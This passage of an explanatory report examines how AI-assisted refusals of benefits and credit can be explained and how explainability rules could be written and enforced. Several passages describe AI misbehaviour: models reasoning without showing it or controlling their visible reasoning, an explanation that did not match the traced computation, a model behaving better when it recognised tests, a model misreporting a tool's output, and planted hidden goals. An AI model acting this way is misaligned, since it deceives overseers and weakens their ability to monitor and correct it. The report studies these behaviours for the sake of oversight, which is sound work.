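AISI had expected a decline, and *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews in May to set out how oversight could erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the properties were weakening faster than expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour would require long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

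OpenAI's own research helps to explain the trend. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without visible text and how well they can control what their visible text contains. Models got better at reasoning without visible text as they got better at predicting text in the first stage of training, which is measured by a fall in *perplexity*. Some changes to the network's design also improved this reasoning. Later training, using rewards or text generated by other models, could increase control over the visible text.

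Better text prediction is one of developers' main goals, so they may be making visible reasoning less informative without meaning to. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link and calls on all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models. Wang and colleagues caution that both abilities are imperfect proxies, because a model that can work without writing may still write down what it does. Even so, they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through visible reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

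The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this lack of control as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had substantially more control than its predecessors. A regulator that approved visible reasoning as an explanation in March would have had to reconsider by September.

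Developers may be able to slow or reverse the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards a model when its visible reasoning is informative about its output. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and made other models' reasoning more relevant to their answers. But a neat rationalisation is also informative about the output, since a reader can predict the answer from it. The method would therefore have to pass hint tests before a claimant could rely on the result.

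The benefits office may not have the full text of the model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text, and some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. Summarizing can lose further information. Developers have understandable reasons to withhold the full text, because competitors could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

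### What researchers can read inside the model

Researchers can also try to examine the model's internal computation. A single unit in a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so they train a second network to break the model's activity into patterns called *features*. Each feature is active only occasionally and often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a city or a rhyme. An *attribution graph* then shows, for one input, which features were active and how strongly each contributed to others and to the output. Researchers check the graph by suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as predicted.

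In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Their graph of the computation showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, while the other calculated its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation was clear, but it didn't match the method the researchers had traced.

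Such methods cover only part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a companion paper on a smaller model, a version of the network rebuilt from features chose the same next word as the original about half the time. Anthropic also said that a researcher needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, while the claimant's file has 6,000 words and the office has many other claimants.

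Developers have nevertheless found the methods useful in safety assessments, where they can spend weeks on one model. For its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked for internal patterns associated with the model recognising that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggested that it behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them. For the Claude Opus 4.6 card in 2026, the company used attribution graphs to investigate why the model sometimes misreported a software tool's output. One cause was that the model had already worked out its own answer, which overrode the tool's.

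That second finding would matter to a benefits office whose model looks up savings in a database. The developer could use the finding to fix the fault or warn customers, though it would not show whether the fault had affected a particular claim.

Jordan Taylor, the first author of both AISI reports, gave a fairly positive personal view in May 2026, saying that if researchers deliberately give a model a hidden goal that it is aware of, others can usually find it, for example by looking inside the model. Taylor added that oversight may be unusually easy today compared with what is coming. Finding a planted goal is also easier than explaining a single decision, because the investigators know what kind of thing they are looking for.

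### What the office could honestly say

None of the three explanations gives the office a reason for the refusal that it could vouch for as the model's own. It can still give the claimant a true and useful letter:

"We refused your claim because your savings of €11,400 are above the limit of €10,000. The figure comes from your bank statement of 3 March. A language model found it and recommended refusal. A caseworker then checked the figure against the statement and made the decision."

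The claimant can reply that €3,000 of the money belongs to her sister, who shares the account. Her own savings are then €8,400, which is below the limit. She needs to know nothing about the network to make this argument. The letter also covers much of what Article 86 of the AI Act requires, namely the system's role and the main elements of the decision. (Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.)

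The office should not write "the model refused you only because of your savings", since nobody has established that. It should not present the model's own explanation in the letter as a finding. The letter is honest only if the caseworker checked the statement. If she approved the draft after ten seconds, the reason in the letter is a justification that nobody at the office had considered.

Judgements are harder to explain than calculations. Suppose the claim depends on whether an illness prevents the claimant from working, and the model condenses 60 pages of medical notes into one. If the summary omits a consultant's letter, a caseworker who reads only the summary won't notice. The office could send the claimant the summary and a list of the documents behind it, because she knows her medical history and might spot the gap. This is only a partial safeguard because, as the FCA's experiment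 showed, omissions are easy to miss.

A supervisor should receive much more: the exact version and settings of the model, the office's instructions, the documents, the original draft, any visible reasoning, the caseworker's changes and the time she spent. With this record, the supervisor might discover that the office had told the model to count the full balance of every account in a claimant's name. The mistake would then come from a sentence that the office's own staff wrote and anyone can read, and it would affect every claimant with a joint account.

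The supervisor can also use the record to run experiments, which don't require her to trust any descriptions the model generates of itself. To find out whether the claimant's surname matters, she could run the file 100 times as it is and 100 times with a different surname. If the model recommends refusal 83 times with the real name and 62 times with the other, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only ten runs of each, a result of eight against six would show almost nothing. She would have to repeat the experiment with other names and files before drawing conclusions about a whole group.

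| Evidence | What it can establish about the refusal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when asked why | A possible reason, which staff can check against the file | Whether that reason affected the draft |
| Visible reasoning | Facts and rules that appeared in the text before the draft | Influences that the text omits |
| Features and attribution graphs | Some of the internal steps, for a short extract | Most of the computation for a whole file |
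| Record of sources, instructions and human checks | What went in, what came out, and what people did with it | Why the model interpreted a document as it did |

The record is the only one of the four that the office can produce routinely and an outsider can verify. But the office keeps the record itself, and could keep it badly. If the provider withdraws that version of the model, the supervisor can no longer repeat the runs. A thick file of procedures can also distract from the fact that nobody looked at the consultant's letter.

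### What the EU code asks providers to document

The model's provider holds some of what the supervisor needs. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think it somewhat eases the problem of firms relying on models they did not build, because its transparency chapter includes a model documentation form.

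The form covers the model's architecture and size, its input and output types, its intended and acceptable uses, how the provider trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training took. Its entry for "decision rationale" covers the engineers' design choices during training. The form does not require the provider to explain individual outputs or report how faithful the model's explanations are. Companies that build products on the model receive part of this information, and the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request more, but the code gives claimants no right to it.

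A separate chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models, which could pose risks on a very large scale. Their providers send the AI Office a report on each model. Researchers had asked developers to report monitorability in a 2025 position paper, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, says that the code turns this reporting into a filing with the AI Office. The chapter also mentions transparency into visible reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure. The chapter aims to prevent disasters, but a supervisor of benefits offices could use the same information to judge how much weight to give a model's visible reasoning.

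Comparing one provider's figures with another's would be hard at present. Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose and found that none reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. The companies rely mostly on private in-house tests and measure different things. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish results for all three kinds of unfaithfulness and let qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, read the original reasoning text. A benefits office could then choose the model with the better record. But even if a model's reasoning mentioned 95% of the hints in a test, the office could not tell whether the reasoning given for this claimant's refusal had left something out.

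## How can an explainability duty be written and enforced?

Lawmakers who want organisations to check the facts behind their explanations can write the duty in four main ways. They can state a broad principle, prescribe a method, require a documented process, or require a result and test for it. Most rules mix these approaches, but each gives a firm a different way to comply only on paper.

### A broad principle

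The GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" is a broad principle, so lawmakers don't have to amend it for every new kind of model. But companies may learn what the words require only after years of litigation, as in CK's case. The CFPB's *Innovation spotlight* suggested that doubts about how AI fits existing rules might be slowing its adoption, especially in deciding who gets credit.

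A company can comply on paper by sending everyone the same general text. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000 for a similar failure. The company had automatically rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit records, and did not properly explain why when they asked. It accepted the fine (HmbBfDI, *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, 2025).

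HmbBfDI's annual report, *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), explains that the answers were too general for customers to follow the decisions. When a company collects the data, it must explain in understandable terms which criteria its system uses. If an applicant then asks, the company must also tell her which factors decided her case.

The company and the authority agreed on new wording for refusals, which the authority considered understandable and compatible with the company's legitimate secrets. The authority also reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated. However, the annual report doesn't reproduce the wording, so other lenders can't copy it. The report also doesn't mention any test of whether customers understood the wording or whether the factors named were the ones the system had used.

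Berlin's data protection authority had fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 in a similar case in 2023. According to Enforcement Tracker, the customer had a good credit history and a high income. The Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, said companies must justify automated decisions in a "valid and comprehensible manner", as quoted in IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*.

In both cases, the refusals were surprising because the customers had good credit. Someone with a mediocre record who receives an equally vague letter has less reason to complain. A supervisor should therefore inspect a random sample of a company's answers alongside the case files, as well as the answers people complain about.

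### A prescribed method

The commentary on Regulation B comes close to prescribing a method by giving two accepted ways to choose the main reasons for a refusal. With a prescribed method, lenders know what to do and examiners can repeat the calculation, but the method can become outdated. Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) points out that the commentary had not changed materially in more than 20 years. Both accepted methods require points for each factor. A neural network doesn't produce these points, so the lender first has to create them with a tool such as SHAP, and the commentary has no rules for doing this.

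Pérez-Cruz and colleagues include a more modern version in their list of IAIS options. It would let insurers use complex AI only alongside tools such as SHAP or LIME. An insurer could comply on paper by running the software and filing charts that nobody reads. It could also choose a reference group that hides the influence of an awkward factor. An inspector would therefore need to examine the reference data, how the insurer groups its inputs, and the code that turns the results into sentences.

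A fixed list of reasons is a cruder method, and it fails when the real reason isn't on the list. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that this happened at Earnest, a student loan company that settled the case for $2.5 million. The settlement was announced on 10 July 2025 (DLA Piper, *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models*, 2025).

According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's employees chose up to three reasons for a refusal from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational factors, such as the rank of an applicant's school, even though these affected the score. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee with no insight into the scoring model then had to work out why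 it had refused the applicant. Earnest denies the allegations.

### A documented process

The OCC's 2021 handbook for bank examiners had a process clause which, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe it, required someone to determine whether a model was explainable enough for its particular use if its soundness was difficult to evaluate. The clause could cover any model, and an examiner could quickly check whether anyone had made this determination. But a bank could comply by recording in meeting minutes that the level of explainability was appropriate. When the OCC withdrew the handbook, it also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

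Firms don't always follow their own processes. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending policy, but that the officer never received one. An inspector who read only the policy would have missed this.

It would be better to take one past refusal and find out who approved the criterion that counted against the applicant, what evidence they had, and whether the letter mentioned it. This requires good records, which take staff time to keep. The settlement requires Earnest to keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction and a record of how the company used it. Earnest must also keep documentation of its algorithmic decisions for four years. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) noted that Europe's standards for logging what AI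 systems do were not yet final in June.

### A required result

A result-based clause in the same settlement requires Earnest to have methods that allow "validation of the accuracy of each reason on every individual Adverse Action Notice". Earnest must also have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions. The settlement doesn't define "interpretable" or specify how to validate a reason.

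Earnest must review its own compliance, correct any problems and report on that review to the Attorney General, then report annually for three years. The Attorney General can also request raw data about Massachusetts consumers. The document states that it does not approve Earnest's practices, so other lenders can't rely on it to show what is sufficient.

Federal examiners had found a similar problem at car lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand inputs. According to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025), the lenders had not checked whether their procedures for choosing reasons produced accurate results. The examiners told them to test and validate those procedures. The lenders reported on their efforts, and the examiners were still reviewing those reports at publication. The bureau didn't name the lenders or report any penalty.

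The two American cases rest on the duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B to give specific reasons. This duty remains in force, although the CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on complex algorithms in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the withdrawal notice did not question the content of any of them. In July 2025, Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the settlement as an example of states acting while federal enforcement shrinks. Lawmakers who want an explanation duty to last should therefore put its essential parts in a statute or regulation.

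The main drawback of a result-based duty is that somebody has to design and run a test. If the lender does both, it can pass without achieving the result the duty requires. For example, it could compare its letters with the output of the explanation software that produced them. Every letter might match, but this would only show that the lender had copied the output correctly.

### A worked clause for credit refusals

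A stronger clause could give the supervisor most of the testing. This hypothetical version has one part on faithfulness and one on comprehension:

"(1) Before using a model to refuse credit, a lender must file with the supervisor the model, the method and reference group it uses to choose reasons, and its rule for turning the results into text. The reasons in each refusal letter must be those the filed method produces. (2) In a test the supervisor has approved, at least 75% of recipients must correctly state why the lender refused them and what would have changed the result."

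Suppose a lender sends 50,000 refusal letters a year. The supervisor draws 300 at random from the lender's full records, reruns the model and the filed explanation method, and finds that six letters gave the wrong reasons. The estimated error rate is 2%, or 1,000 letters a year, and the true rate probably lies between 0.7% and 4.3%. The lender should correct all six letters whatever the rate. The rate helps the supervisor decide whether to order a wider review.

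Filing in advance stops a lender from changing the reference group to suit each letter, as the bank did in the earlier example to make income disappear. A lender could still file a single group that suits it in every letter, so the supervisor needs the power to reject a filing. The supervisor could, for instance, insist on a reference person whom the lender would have approved. The lender should also file its software settings, including the starting number for any random sampling, so that the supervisor can reproduce the results exactly.

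The lender must also file again when the model changes, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model, and some models update themselves as new data arrive. The clause could require the lender to test each update on a fixed set of 1,000 applications. If the decision or the main reason changes for any of them, the lender would have to file the new version before using it.

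For the second part, suppose 400 recipients each answer two multiple-choice questions and 320 get both right. The estimate is 80%, and its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) ≈ 0.039,

or about 4 percentage points. The true share is probably between 76% and 84%, so the lender passes comfortably at 75%. If the pass mark were 80%, the result would be inconclusive. A rule could then require the whole range to be above the mark, in which case the lender would need 335 correct recipients instead of 320. Testing 1,600 people would halve the margin.

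The margin accounts only for chance. If the lender invited 2,000 people and 400 replied, those who replied may be unusually good readers. If only 60% of the 1,600 who didn't reply would have answered correctly, the figure for everyone would be 64%, and the lender should fail. An independent research firm could reduce this problem by paying people to take part and following up with those who don't reply.

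### Setting the pass mark

Someone has to decide how many people must understand a refusal letter, because no experiment can determine that number. Lenders have an interest in a low pass mark, and a standards committee with many lenders on it may share that interest. The supervisor is a better choice to set the mark, provided it consults the public and publishes its reasons. It could begin by testing the letters several lenders already send, then set the mark at a level the better letters reach.

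Whoever writes the questions partly controls the result. "Did your debts count against you?" is much easier to answer than "Would you have been approved with the same debts and a higher income?" A lender could score 90% and pass with the first question, but score 60% and fail with the second. The supervisor should therefore approve the questions and the pass mark together.

An overall result can also hide large differences between groups. The 320 correct recipients might break down as follows:

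| Recipients | Tested | Both answers right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers of the letter's language | 300 | 255 | 85% |
| Others | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| All | 400 | 320 | 80% |

The lender passes even though about a third of the smaller group misunderstood the letter. A limit on the gap between groups would be a poor remedy, because the lender could meet it by making the letter harder for native speakers. A minimum level of understanding for each group avoids this, but the lender must test more people, because with only 100 people in the smaller group, the margin of error is about 9 points.

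The supervisor also can't set a minimum for every possible group. If it tests ten groups separately, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good letter, about 40% of good letters will fail at least one. It should choose a few groups in advance, such as people with limited literacy or a different first language.

Lenders would write their letters to pass the test. A lender might print the two answers in large type and cut everything else, including a second reason that the applicant could have disputed. That letter would fail the first part of the clause if the filed rule required all the main reasons. A letter with five pages of accurate figures could meet the first part but would fail the second. The supervisor could also change the questions from year to year, include one that can't be answered from the letter, and plant a mistake in some of the test cases to see whether people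 find it. The test would do some good if it led lenders to choose models that are easier to explain.

### Models from other companies

A lender can't file a method for a model it isn't allowed to examine. This could be a common problem. In the 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey, half of the firms only partly understood their AI because it came from third parties.

The United Arab Emirates requires firms to fully understand any model they buy, which is the strictest guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe. This gives banks a good reason to demand information from vendors. But taken literally, it would rule out every large language model, since even the developers don't fully understand them. A bank that wants to keep such a model may simply claim to understand it.

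Japan's guidance says a firm may have to validate a vendor's model with the best information available. American guidance from 2011 allowed banks to rely more on *sensitivity analysis* (changing the inputs and observing the output) and *benchmarking* (comparing the model with another one). New guidance replaced it in April 2026, with what Sullivan & Cromwell call streamlined expectations for vendor models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* notes that a bank may not receive the vendor's code, data or methodology. It says sound practice still includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and monitoring its results, but the guidance isn't enforceable.

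The flexible approach is more realistic, but a bank could do both kinds of analysis and still be unable to explain why it refused a particular customer. The worked clause would require less understanding than the Emirati rule but more access than the American one. The lender would need to know what the inputs are and be able to run the vendor's model on altered applications. Eight such runs were enough to explain the refused loan. The vendor would also have to keep old versions of the model available and give notice before changing it.

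If a vendor worries that a competitor could copy its model by running it often enough, it could keep the model on its own computers and record every run. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get even this access, so lawmakers should place the duty to provide access on vendors as well. If a vendor still refused, the lender could not use its model to turn people down.

### What supervisors need

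The supervisor needs a legal right to run the model, whoever owns it, and staff with the skills to assess it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that training such staff is not easy, because even readable models can be hard to understand. They also report that FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, looked more closely at explainability where firms had to justify decisions to clients, auditors or others. It examined what drove an application's results and how the application behaved under different conditions.

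The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* describe data scientists and software engineers working alongside examiners, lawyers and economists. When they examined credit card lenders, they used open-source tools to build alternatives to the lenders' models. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that seemed able to reduce racial disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. A team like this should easily be able to rerun 300 refusals.

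Many authorities have less time for such work. HmbBfDI received more than 4,200 complaints in 2025, over 60% more than the year before, and almost 1,500 requests for advice. Its head, Thomas Fuchs, thinks part of the increase comes from chatbots, which help people write complaints and often wrongly tell them they are in the right. An authority that has to answer every complaint may have no staff left to draw a random sample, even though the sample could reveal a systematic fault affecting thousands of people who never complained.

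Supervision may also be split between authorities. At the end of 2025, a German bill proposed giving supervision of the AI Act to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy. HmbBfDI objected that the Act assigns some sensitive uses, including law enforcement and migration, to data protection authorities. It also warned that Hamburg's government departments would have to deal with two supervisors whenever they used AI with personal data. Hammer sees a similar problem in American finance and proposes a senior AI function to coordinate the regulators. Two authorities that supervise the same lender could at least agree on one filing and share the results of each rerun, so that the lender can't give them different accounts of the same refusal.
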